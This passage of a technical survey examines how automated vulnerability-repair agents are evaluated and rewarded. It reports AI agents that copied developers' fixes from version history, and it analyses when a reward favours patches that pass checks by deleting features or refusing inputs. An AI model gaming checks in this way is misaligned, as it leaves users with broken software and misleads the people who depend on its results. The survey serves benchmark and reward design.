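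On the crashing set, PatchBench checks only for sanitizer errors, so a program can pass this check by refusing an input instead of processing it. The patch for PHP's `range()` that refuses exactly the calls that used to crash would therefore satisfy the three fuzzing-based conditions. Only a unit test could catch a disabling patch of this kind.

### What eleven agents achieved on PatchBench

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, including OpenHands, an open-source agent, with several models. Three others came from the AIxCC final: Team Atlanta's Atlantis, Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck. The prompt asked for a functionally correct fix of the root cause, but the only commands it supplied for checking a patch were to compile the program and replay the PoC. The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed each check:

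| Agent | PoC stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Unit tests passed | Output matched | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 89.7 | 80.3 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 78.9 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 47.9 |
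| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup | 72.3 | 58.2 | 81.2 | 77.5 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 74.6 | 71.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 78.4 | 73.7 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 68.5 | 60.6 | 29.6 |
| Average | 83.1 | 65.9 | 79.9 | 75.5 | 45.3 |

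Counting only stopped PoCs overstates the agents' success and ranks them badly. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its solved rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

The unit-test and output columns seem to include patches that didn't stop the PoC, since some agents passed those checks more often than they stopped it. A patch that changes very little can therefore do well in both columns. This hardly matters for Codex, which stopped nearly every PoC, but its output still differed from the reference in about a fifth of tasks.

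Unit tests rejected far more patches here than in the Northwestern study, where the old suites rejected 3% to 5%. The tasks here are harder, which probably explains part of the gap. The newer project versions may also include tests developers wrote for the original fix.

Shen and colleagues then removed only the output check. The solved rate rose by 8.1 points on average, with increases ranging from 4.7 points for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5. About 15% of the patches that stopped every known crashing input and passed the unit tests still produced different output on benign inputs.

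For Codex, this came to 18 patches. Shen and colleagues reviewed them all and judged every one wrong, so the output check raised no false alarms in this group. That is encouraging for comparing outputs, but 18 patches from one agent is a small sample.

### Four ways the patches failed

Shen and colleagues also sorted the failures into four patterns. They concentrated on patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check:

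| Pattern | Example | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| The check is local and too narrow | RDKit: the patch enlarges one array just before it overflows, but other inputs carry the same bad values into different arrays | 41 of 81 for Codex, 47 of 87 for Claude Code, 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| The patch is in the wrong place and leaves or causes wrong behaviour | Assimp, which reads 3D models: a rewritten loop stops the overflow but changes the number of faces | No total; 15 of the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output check |
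| The patch deletes the operation or the feature | nDPI: the patch removes the block that extracts metadata | No total |
| The check is too broad and refuses benign inputs | None given | No total; 3 of the same 18 |

The agents wrote checks that were too narrow more often than checks that were too broad. Disabling patches are therefore probably a minority of the failures, but the totals are missing, so it is impossible to say how small. The patterns also overlap, because a patch in the wrong place can disable functionality too, for example if it makes Assimp drop a valid face from a model.

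The choice of tasks affects both the failure rate and the mix of patterns. If the cause is far from the crash, an agent that patches near the crash is likely to write a narrow check or leave some wrong behaviour in place. In SEC-bench, whose tasks weren't selected for distant causes, the developers' fix was outside the crash stack in only 92 of 300 tasks. Agents would probably do better on a typical set of vulnerabilities, and deletions and over-broad checks could make up a different share of their mistakes.

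Even PatchBench's full set of checks accepts some bad patches. Manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches and 6.8% of the Atlantis patches that passed still left part of the cause in place.

### DeepDiff and the unpatched program

Sarker and Lahiri designed DeepDiff for situations without a reference patch. It searches for a witness, which is a benign input on which the candidate patch changes the vulnerable program's observable behaviour. One witness proves that the patch is functionally divergent. If DeepDiff finds none, the patch counts as plausible, but an untried input could still be a witness.

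In DeepDiff, observable behaviour means the values that the program writes to variables in the affected function. The tool works as follows:

1. Find the affected function from the crash report or the patch, and add code that records each write.
2. Run *V* and *V*ₚ on a benign input.
3. Remove differences that don't matter, such as memory addresses and the order of the writes.
4. If the two records still differ, return the input as a witness. Otherwise, go on to the next input.

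For the OpenSC patch with the negated condition, any valid name is a witness.

Because DeepDiff records variables, the objection to AutoPatchBench applies to it too. A correct patch may rename a variable or add a new one, and DeepDiff can mistake this for a change in behaviour. It can also miss a loss of functionality that shows up only in another function, because it records only the affected function.

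Sarker and Lahiri tested DeepDiff on patches for 118 memory-safety vulnerabilities. They made 496 wrong patches by mutating developers' fixes, then discarded the 245 that still crashed on the PoC. They added 134 patches that were either the developers' own or equivalent to them to the remaining 251, for a total of 385 candidates.

DeepDiff flagged 64% of the wrong patches and 18% of the correct ones. As a baseline, Sarker and Lahiri ran the patched programs on benign inputs and flagged a patch only if the program crashed or failed to build. This caught 6% of the wrong patches. The difference shows how much a comparison adds to simply running the patched program, but not how much DeepDiff adds to a project's tests, because the baseline didn't include any.

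The mutated patches also differ from what an agent would write. A developer's fix with one operator changed keeps its original shape, whereas an agent might delete a block or add a check somewhere else. Some mutated patches may have no witness. If a mutation changed the parser's limit from 64 to 65 bytes, the patch would be incomplete, but the patched program would still handle every benign input correctly. DeepDiff's 64% is therefore not an estimate of how many disabling patches it would catch. Unlike PatchBench, the dataset is also skewed towards flaws that are easy to locate, because it includes only those where the vulnerability and the fix are in the same function.

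The false alarms would matter more in practice than in this dataset, where most of the patches were wrong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patches are wrong. At the same rates, DeepDiff would flag 64 of them, along with 162 of the 900 correct ones, so almost three quarters of its warnings would be false. Sarker and Lahiri traced 29% of the false alarms to weaknesses in how the tool records and compares writes. Some of the others came from changes the developers intended.

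### How the choice of inputs changes DeepDiff's results

DeepDiff can find a difference only if an input reaches it. Sarker and Lahiri compared several sources of benign inputs, most of which rely on a language model, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Source of inputs | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random and systematic changes to the PoC | 10% | 6% |
| Inputs by the model, given the code, the PoC and the crash report | 46% | 16% |
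| Inputs by the model, based on differences it predicted for that patch | 64% | 18% |
| The same, but using the inputs made for all patches | 71% | 30% |

Changing bytes in the PoC produces poor inputs, perhaps because they are often malformed or never reach the changed code. The best inputs come from asking the model to predict a difference in behavior. It reads both versions and describes a condition on the input, the path each version would take and how the results would differ. A separate agent turns this description into an input, which DeepDiff runs.

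The model made 3,039 predictions, and 2,898 of them led to benign inputs. The two versions behaved differently on 1,876 of these inputs, or 65%. When Sarker and Lahiri flagged patches on the predictions alone, they caught 79% of the wrong patches and flagged 19% of the correct ones. This is better than the results from the version that runs the programs, but a prediction gives the developer weaker evidence, since about a third of the inputs didn't show the predicted difference. The model might also do less well on an agent's mistakes than on mutated patches, where a negated condition can look odd to anyone who reads the code.

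Stricter rules reduce the false alarms but catch fewer wrong patches. When DeepDiff required both a prediction that described a visible change in behaviour and a difference confirmed by running the program, it flagged 62% of the wrong patches and 13% of the correct ones. When it required 12 such predictions, without running the program, it flagged none of the correct patches but only 16% of the wrong ones.

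### SlicePatch and web responses

Wang and Meng compare web responses in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing* because web applications often lack usable test suites. Their repair system, SlicePatch, runs the original and patched versions of a PHP application side by side and sends both versions the same variations of the proof-of-concept request. For benign requests, the status codes and page contents must match after the script removes timestamps and random tokens. If they don't, SlicePatch repeats the request to rule out a temporary fault, then gives both responses to the model to revise the patch.

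With GPT-5, SlicePatch repaired 91 of 96 vulnerabilities, compared with 80 when Wang and Meng switched off its differential fuzzing. Across seven models, 1,046 of 7,002 failed attempts (15%) stopped the proof-of-concept exploit but changed the response to a benign request. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o produced 983 of these, and GPT-5 produced one.

A web application can keep changes made by earlier requests, which can make the comparison unreliable. SlicePatch wrongly rejected two correct patches, one in OpenEMR and one in phpMyAdmin, because the vulnerable code shared a path with functions that change permissions or database settings. If such a change succeeds in one copy of the application and fails in the other, later responses differ for reasons unrelated to the patch. Restoring the database between requests would help, but Wang and Meng decided it would slow the system down too much.

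### What differential testing cannot decide

*Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that the general problem of finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable, so a practical tool has to accept missed differences, false reports or both. Even if a comparison finds no difference, the patch may disable a feature that the tested inputs didn't reach.

When a comparison finds a difference, somebody has to decide whether it matters. McKeeman warned that two C compilers can produce different results and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. For a security patch, the comparison can show that the two versions of the program treat an input differently, but not whether the program should handle that input or reject it.

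*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows how often it is unclear whether a difference in behavior makes a patch incorrect. The study used ordinary bugs in Python projects, not vulnerabilities. Of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one generated test. Running all the developers' tests would have missed 215 of these. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the remaining 51.

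In 13 of the 77, the difference arose because the generated patch explicitly handled more situations than the developers' fix, for example with an extra safety check. Such a check might make the program more robust, or it might block something users need. Extra checks are common in patches for vulnerabilities, so reviewers would often have to decide which it does.

Sometimes a difference in behaviour shows that reviewers were wrong to call a patch correct. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on Java bugs in which generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. A second review found that ten of the 16 had been mislabelled and the other six were false alarms.

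## What different scoring rules pay for a disabling patch

Tests and comparisons can show that a patch changed something, but whoever designs the scoring rule must decide how much to penalize the change. Two reasonable rules can give the same patch nearly full marks or none.

### Four rules applied to one deletion

As an invented example, a project has 200 tests, all of which pass with the correct fix. A patch deletes the vulnerable feature, which stops the PoC and makes the three tests that use the feature fail. Four scoring rules might apply:

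- **PoC only.** The patch gets 1 if it stops the PoC and 0 otherwise.
- **PoC and all tests.** The patch gets 1 only if it also passes every test. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, require both on 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs, of which the best system repaired 53.
- **Weighted average.** Half of the score depends on security and half on the share of tests passed.
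- **Penalty for wrong submissions.** The patch gets 1 if it passes everything and −1 if it fails anything. Submitting nothing gets 0.

| Rule | Correct fix | Deletion, three tests fail | Deletion, no test uses the feature | Program left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoC only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PoC and all tests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 1 | 0.9925 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

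If no test uses the feature, the deletion gets full marks under all four rules, because each rule lowers the score only when a test fails.

The average gives the deletion almost as high a score when the tests detect the missing functionality as when they don't. The score also rises as the suite grows. If the developers add 800 tests for other features, the deletion fails 3 tests out of 1,000 instead of 3 out of 200, and its score rises to 0.9985.

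### The Security Repair Score

Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, proposes an average of this kind, called the Security Repair Score:

SRS = *C* × (0.5 × *S* + 0.5 × *F*)

*C* is 1 if the patched program compiles and 0 if it doesn't. *F* is the number of tests that the patched program passes, divided by the number that pass with the developers' fix. *S* combines a PoC test with a static analyser, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it:

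*S* = *P* × (1 − min(*W*after / max(*W*before, 1), 1))

*P* is 1 if the patch stops the PoC and 0 otherwise, and the two *W*s are the numbers of analyser warnings before and after the patch. For the deletion, *C* and *P* are 1, and *F* is 197/200, or 0.985. If no warnings remain, *S* is also 1 and the score is 0.5 + 0.4925 = 0.9925.

Counting warnings can even give the deletion a higher score than a correct fix. Suppose the analyser gave four warnings about the vulnerable feature, and the correct fix removes one of them. The correct fix has an *S* of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 and a score of 0.625. Deleting the feature removes all four warnings and still scores 0.9925. If a correct fix removes no warnings, *S* is 0 and the fix scores 0.5, the same as an unchanged program.

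Al-Maamari tried the score on 64 vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a collection of reproducible flaws in Java projects. A language model received the vulnerable code, the type of weakness and an instruction to preserve all original functionality, and wrote five patches for each flaw. One run timed out, leaving 319 patches. The paper names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another.

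| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the PoC and passed the tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Stopped the PoC but failed a test | 1 | 0.3% |
| Passed the tests but didn't stop the PoC | 33 | 10.3% |
| Failed both | 164 | 51.4% |
| Didn't compile | 42 | 13.2% |

Only one patch was secure but broke tests. Al-Maamari also classifies four patches as removing too much functionality, but all four failed both checks, so they didn't stop the PoC. Disabling patches may have been rare in this experiment, but the 79 successes were judged only by automatic checks, and some could have removed behaviour that no test covers. For example, the model did best on endless loops, where it stopped the PoC and passed the tests 45% of the time. A hard-coded iteration limit would also pass both checks, as the limits in PDFBox did.

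The average score was 0.542, although only a quarter of the patches passed. The paper's averages imply that the 164 patches that failed both checks still passed about 93% of the tests, so a typical one scored nearly 0.5. Al-Maamari concludes that models preserve functionality much better than they fix security. That is probably true of this model, but even an unchanged program would get the full functionality score.

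The warnings seem not to have affected these results. The mean of *S* was 0.251, or 80/319, so all 80 patches that stopped the PoC apparently received the maximum security score. The problem with the warning count would appear only on code that produces analyser warnings.

### How the Cyber Grand Challenge charged for lost function

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, was an earlier competition for automatic systems. Each system received compiled programs with hidden flaws and could field a repaired version of each one. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. They knew that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so they multiplied three numbers:

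score = availability × security × evaluation

In the final, the security score was 2 if no competitor successfully attacked the program in that round and 1 if any did. The evaluation score ranged from 1 to 2, depending on how many competitors the system successfully attacked. The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two measures, one for retained function and one for performance.

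To test for retained function, each program's author wrote a generator that could produce thousands of tests, each with its own way of judging the answer. This is a much better safeguard than an ordinary regression suite, but it was practical only because the organisers commissioned the programs for the competition. According to DARPA's *CGC FAQ*, availability fell faster than linearly as tests failed, so a program that passed 98.5% of them would have an availability of at most about 0.985.

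The organisers scored performance by the largest increase in processor time, elapsed time, memory or file size, after dividing the file-size increase by four. In the final, a program could use 5% more time or memory, or be 20% larger, without losing points. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* shows how a team could estimate the increase in processor time by dividing the repaired program's total over all the tests by the reference program's total and subtracting one. If the reference program took 10 seconds and the repaired one 10.4, the overhead was 4% and the team lost no points for it.

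The table gives the score for one program in one round of the final, assuming that the system attacks nobody and its patch doesn't slow the program down:

| Program in use | A competitor can attack the original | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 |
| Correctly repaired | 2 | 2 |
| Feature deleted, 98.5% of tests pass | At most 1.97 | At most 1.97 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the security and availability scores, unlike averaging them, makes it impossible to win by destroying the program. Because of a bug, one team's system left replacements with zero availability in place, and it would have scored higher with the vulnerable originals. But multiplying penalizes a small loss of function only slightly more than averaging does. The performance penalty doesn't discourage removing functionality either, because deleted code uses no time or memory. It does discourage patches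 that add checks.

The organisers had padded each program with a PDF file and a calculation over its contents, so that a small patch wouldn't look like a huge proportional increase. Some teams found that they could safely remove both and use the room this freed for general-purpose protection. Price and colleagues had hoped that the performance penalty would encourage targeted fixes instead.

The final also penalised patching itself by giving a program no score in the round when a team replaced it, because the organisers wanted to reflect the effect of downtime. Teams later told the organisers that this had led some of them to delay patches or avoid replacing a program twice.

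Deducting points for lost function and downtime can therefore make it attractive to leave a flaw alone. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) recalculated the final's scores from the published data and found that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points. The third-placed system scored 254,452, so doing nothing could have won the $750,000 third prize. The estimate may be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against the originals. But it fits with the organisers' count that competitors successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 sets of programs. The original programs in the other 62 sets already had the top security score.

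In the qualifying round, the organisers ran their own attacks, and a program that stopped none of them scored zero. This rule removes the reward for doing nothing, but a patch that stops every attack by deleting functionality still scores almost as well as a correct repair.

### The accuracy multiplier in AIxCC

AIxCC, the successor competition, required a patch to pass all the functional tests. A successful patch earned 6 points at the start of a challenge, falling steadily to 3 at the deadline. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also sets out a penalty for wrong submissions. It multiplies a team's points on each challenge by

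*AM* = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. Submissions include PoVs, patches and judgements about bug reports.

| Accurate share *r* | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | None |
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 6% |
| 40% | 0.8704 | 13% |
| 20% | 0.5904 | 41% |
| 10% | 0.3439 | 66% |

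Zhang and colleagues write that the shape is meant to leave room for exploration while punishing very low accuracy. It leaves a lot of room. Suppose a team earns 8 points on a challenge with one PoV and one patch, both accurate. A single wrong submission lowers *r* to 2/3 and the team's score by 0.1 points. The team would lose half of its 8 points only after 11 wrong submissions.

The multiplier still kept Theori out of second place in the final. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists each team's points by category and its total. Theori's categories add up to 227.0, but its total was 210.7, so it lost about 7%. Trail of Bits lost only 0.3% and finished second with 219.4.

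But the multiplier does almost nothing about disabling patches:

| What happens to the patch | Points | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every PoV for a vulnerability and passes the tests | 3 to 6 | Accurate |
| Passes the tests but fixes no known vulnerability | 0 | Inaccurate |
| Doesn't apply or build | 0 | Inaccurate |
| Builds but fails a functional test | 0 | Neither |

A deletion that the tests catch falls in the last row, so the team isn't penalised. The organisers reasoned that developers normally revise a patch when it fails the project's tests, and that a system might have no way to run those tests. Both points are fair, but a team could keep submitting deletions until one passed. A patch that keeps the feature but misses the flaw does lower the team's accuracy.

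Two other parts of the scoring helped deletions that the tests missed. A patch had to stop the PoVs found by all the teams, which deleting the faulty code would usually do but a narrow check might not. Points also fell over time, so a deletion submitted at once would earn 6 points, while a careful fix submitted halfway to the deadline would earn 4.5.

The main deterrents were outside the scoring formula. People reviewed the patches after the round, and the rules warned that unrealistic patches that hide a flaw could lead to disqualification. Neither safeguard is practical when a program automatically scores millions of attempts.

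### When a training reward favours disabling

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. A lenient score makes an evaluation's results misleading, and when used as a reward it can also change what the model does.

Let *q* be the probability that an honest attempt passes the checks, meaning one that tries to remove the flaw and keep the feature. Let *c* be the probability that the suite catches a disabling patch. If a patch gets 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise, an honest attempt earns *q* on average and a disabling one earns 1 − *c*. The reward therefore favours disabling when

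1 − *c* > *q*

This assumes that a disabling patch always builds and stops the PoC. If it does so with probability *d*, its average reward is *d*(1 − *c*). It also assumes that both kinds of patch take the model equal effort, and that the model tries both often enough for the difference in their rewards to affect training.

| Honest attempt passes (*q*) | Suite catches disabling (*c*) | Average reward for disabling | The reward favours |
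|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.5 | Honest attempts |
| 30% | 50% | 0.5 | Disabling |
| 30% | 90% | 0.1 | Honest attempts |
| 5% | 90% | 0.1 | Disabling |

The danger is greatest on hard vulnerabilities. If a test suite catches 90% of disabling patches, the other 10% still pass, so disabling the functionality works better than an honest repair that succeeds only 5% of the time. A model could learn to repair easy flaws properly and remove functionality to block the hard ones, and its average pass rate would still look excellent.

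Some common training methods may strengthen this effect. GRPO, for example, samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Kim and colleagues used a version of it to train a model that finds relevant code for Team Atlanta's patching agents. If a group contains seven failed attempts at a real fix and one patch that passes by deleting functionality, training pushes the model towards the deletion and away from the other attempts, because the deletion scores 1, the failures score 0, and the average is 0.125.

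However, training can only reinforce what the model tries. If one attempt in 1,000 is a deletion and the model makes eight attempts at each task, fewer than 1% of tasks will have a deletion among their eight attempts. The inequality shows which way training would push the model, but not how quickly the model would change or whether it would change at all.

An agent that can run the tests before submitting has another option. It can try an honest repair first and fall back on a deletion if that fails. If the two outcomes are independent, it passes with probability

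*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)

With *q* at 60% and *c* at 80%, this comes to 68%. The inequality favours honest attempts here, since 0.2 is less than 0.6, but the fallback still raises the reward, as it does whenever the suite misses some disabling patches and honest attempts sometimes fail.

These results depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose failed honest attempts leave the flaw in place and break nothing. Under the Security Repair Score, each failure then scores 0.5, so honest attempts average 0.5 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is their success rate. A deletion that fails three of 200 tests scores 0.9925. Even if the suite catches every deletion, deleting scores higher on average unless honest attempts succeed more than 98.5% of the time.

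Partial credit is still useful in training. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes sparse pass-or-fail feedback as the main difficulty in training models for program repair. It recommends running the patched program as the main source of reward and adding other signals only to make the feedback denser or more stable. Partial credit for passing tests could serve that purpose on patches that don't yet stop the PoC, as long as a failed test still rules out a high score.

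A penalty of −1 for every failure doesn't change which kind of patch scores higher on average. Honest attempts average 2*q* − 1 and disabling patches average 1 − 2*c*, so comparing them gives the same inequality as before. But when both averages are negative, the penalty makes giving up the best choice, which could be useful if the model can report that it has found no good fix.

Penalizing only patches that break tests works better. Suppose a disabling patch loses *k* points if the suite catches it, which happens with probability *c*, and other failures score zero. Disabling then averages 1 − *c* − *kc*, while attempting a real fix averages *q*. With *q* at 10% and *c* at 30%, disabling is still the better choice until *k* reaches 2. If *c* is zero, no penalty is large enough. AIxCC does the opposite, lowering accuracy when a patch fails to fix the flaw but not when it fails the functional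 tests.

### How stronger checks change the reward

Adding more PoCs makes a reward stricter, but by itself it can also make disabling functionality more attractive. *P2Patch* keeps the exploits used to build a patch separate from the ones used to score it. In 41% of its runs, an attacking agent found a new way to exploit the flaw after the patch stopped the original PoC.

Suppose honest attempts pass 50% of the time with one PoC, and extra PoCs reject 41% of those that pass. Then *q* falls to about 30%. A deletion that removes the faulty code also stops the new PoCs, so its chance of passing doesn't change. If *c* is 60%, disabling still earns 0.4, while an honest attempt drops from 0.5 to about 0.3, so disabling now earns more. *P2Patch* also checks for regressions by comparing the patched program with the earlier version, and a training reward that uses extra PoCs would need a similar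 check.

Hidden tests and differential checks raise *c*, but they can also lower *q*. Suppose a test suite catches half of all disabling patches and *q* is 30%. The expected score is then 0.5 for disabling and 0.3 for an honest attempt. Now suppose we add a differential check that catches 64% of the remaining disabling patches and wrongly rejects 18% of good patches, which are DeepDiff's rates on its own dataset of mostly mutated patches. The expected score falls to 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 for disabling and 0.3 × 0.82 ≈ 0.25 for an honest attempt, so honest repair becomes the better choice.

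Faulty hidden tests can make scoring worse. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined ordinary coding tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, and had language models write extra tests to catch them. Of these extra tests, 61.9% failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected the correct answer. In the worst case, such a test reduces *q* to zero.

A second model judged whether each new test blocked the wrong patch it was meant to catch. Running the tests could check 61 of its positive verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. Of the seven weak tasks it judged repaired, only one was. A new test should therefore pass on the reference patch and fail on a known disabling patch before anyone uses it for training.

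### What happened when developers trained models

There seems to be no published measurement of whether training on PoC-and-test rewards makes models delete features, reject inputs or exit early more often, so the inequality is still a prediction. A laboratory could easily have studied this without publishing the results, and may already know that the drift is real.

One reason for the gap is that much of the research on training models to repair vulnerabilities doesn't run the patches. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes two systems, PairCode and SecRepair, that reward a patch for its similarity to the reference patch. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) explains that datasets of real vulnerabilities lack the build environments and tests needed to run patches at scale. Its system, SeCuRepair, instead uses a reward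 designed to give credit to patches that look different from the reference but mean the same.

A similarity reward would usually give a low score to a patch that deletes a large block, because the reference patch keeps the block. But a reward based mainly on textual similarity could give a nearly perfect score to the negated condition in OpenSC, which differs from a correct condition by one character and makes the function reject every valid name. SeCuRepair's emphasis on meaning should help with such cases if its measure detects the negation.

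Laboratories that train general coding agents do run tests, and they report other ways of cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents repairing code repositories repeatedly obtained the published fix and used it to write their patches. *Maco-RL* (2026) found similar behaviour in training and evaluation. On one task from the web framework Django, the model displayed the developers' fix from the version history and then changed the function. On others, it copied the missing code from a build directory or a second copy of the source.

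Copied fixes normally preserve functionality, so these cases aren't evidence of a drift towards disabling patches, though they may have hidden one. A copied fix passes nearly every time, whatever the tests cover, so it scores higher on average than an honest attempt or a deletion. Once developers remove the fixes that agents copy, deletion could become the highest-scoring shortcut left. Deletions are also harder to spot in a log than a command that fetches the answer, because an agent takes the same steps to delete a block as to repair it.

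The remedies in these reports mostly concern leaks. The *Maco-RL* developers removed the revealing version history, build files and duplicate sources, and restored the protected test files so that agents couldn't change how they were scored. The *MiMo-V2.6* developers also wrote training examples with reasoning that identifies and corrects the shortcut, and they audited the agents throughout training. Similar examples could discourage patches that delete functionality, but someone would first have to identify those patches.

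To measure the drift directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same vulnerabilities, rewarding one for blocking the PoC and passing the existing tests, and the other for also passing hidden functional tests. Both copies and the original model would then patch a separate set of vulnerabilities, and reviewers would count the disabling patches among all attempts, including those that fail.
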